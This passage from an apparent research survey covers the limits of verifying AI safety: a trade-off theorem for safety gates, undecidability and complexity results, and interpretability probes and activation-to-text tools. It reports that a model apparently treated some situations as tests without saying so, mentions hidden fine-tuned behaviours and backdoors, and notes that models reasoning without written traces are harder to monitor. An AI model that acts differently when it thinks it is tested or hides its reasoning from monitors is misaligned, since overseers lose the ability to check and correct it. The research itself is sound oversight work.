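Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on every such gate. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let β be the probability that the gate withholds the action in the safe state, and α the probability that it permits something unsafe in the other. Let δ measure how well the gate's observations distinguish the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

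α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If both states produce identical observations, a gate with a 1% risk must withhold the safe action at least 99% of the time. With δ = 0.2 and a 5% risk, it must withhold it at least 75% of the time. These rates measure the loss caused by the indistinguishability that defeats sound checkers. A gate can avoid this loss only if engineers have already excluded the dangerous state, or if some other action is safe in both states.

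### Using knowledge of how the partner works

A user that knows something about its partner's design can sometimes certify the strong printing goal itself. Suppose a printer has no memory, uses no randomness and prints each text one character at a time, treating a character the same way wherever it appears. If there are 100 characters, one successful test of each shows that the printer will print every possible text. These 100 tests certify infinitely many responses because the description narrows the class of possible printers. The user must have a good reason to believe the description, since no number of tests would establish that the printer has no memory.

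The best reason would be a proof from the printer's program. Several works argue that such a proof is impossible for AI in general. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws the same conclusion for a general AI that can carry out any computation. It also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some such systems may be safe even though a given formal theory cannot prove it.

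These theorems concern a single method that must work for every program. They don't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, just as the halting problem doesn't prevent us from seeing that a three-line program halts. Melo and colleagues themselves recommend building the desired property and a guarantee of halting into a system's architecture, instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards.

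Many properties of a fixed-size neural network are decidable, but checking them takes a great deal of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several such results. Checking even simple properties is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit can be on or off, so 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, and a proof may have to cover a great many of them. For one simplified type of transformer, the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

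Such results describe the worst case, and a developer might train a network that is easy to analyse. The developer would still need an exact statement to prove. "The output stays below 5 for all inputs between 0 and 1" is exact enough, but nobody has a comparable formula for being honest with users.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to find out what a network's internal activity represents, which is a weaker goal than proof. A simple tool is a probe, a small program that reads this activity and reports whether some hidden condition is present. Srivastava shows how to estimate how often the condition occurs using an imperfect probe. Suppose a probe flags 90% of the inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour and 10% of those that don't. If it flags 14% of inputs in actual use, the true share of triggers is about (14 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 5%. This correction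 requires the probe's error rates, and measuring them requires cases where someone already knows whether the condition is present.

Other tools translate the activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe another's internal activity in text, and a second to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activity, but the training does not directly reward accurate explanations. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so in its output, and other methods supported this finding. This is evidence about the condition that, by Santos-Grueiro's theorem, behavioural tests cannot detect.

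Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Success at finding flaws that researchers planted for an experiment also does not show how many natural flaws an auditor would miss, and Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction shows that for some models even complete access to the weights is not enough to find the flaws.

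Two leading teams have scaled back their ambitions for a complete account of a model's inner workings. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

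He also explains why it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Developers now catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
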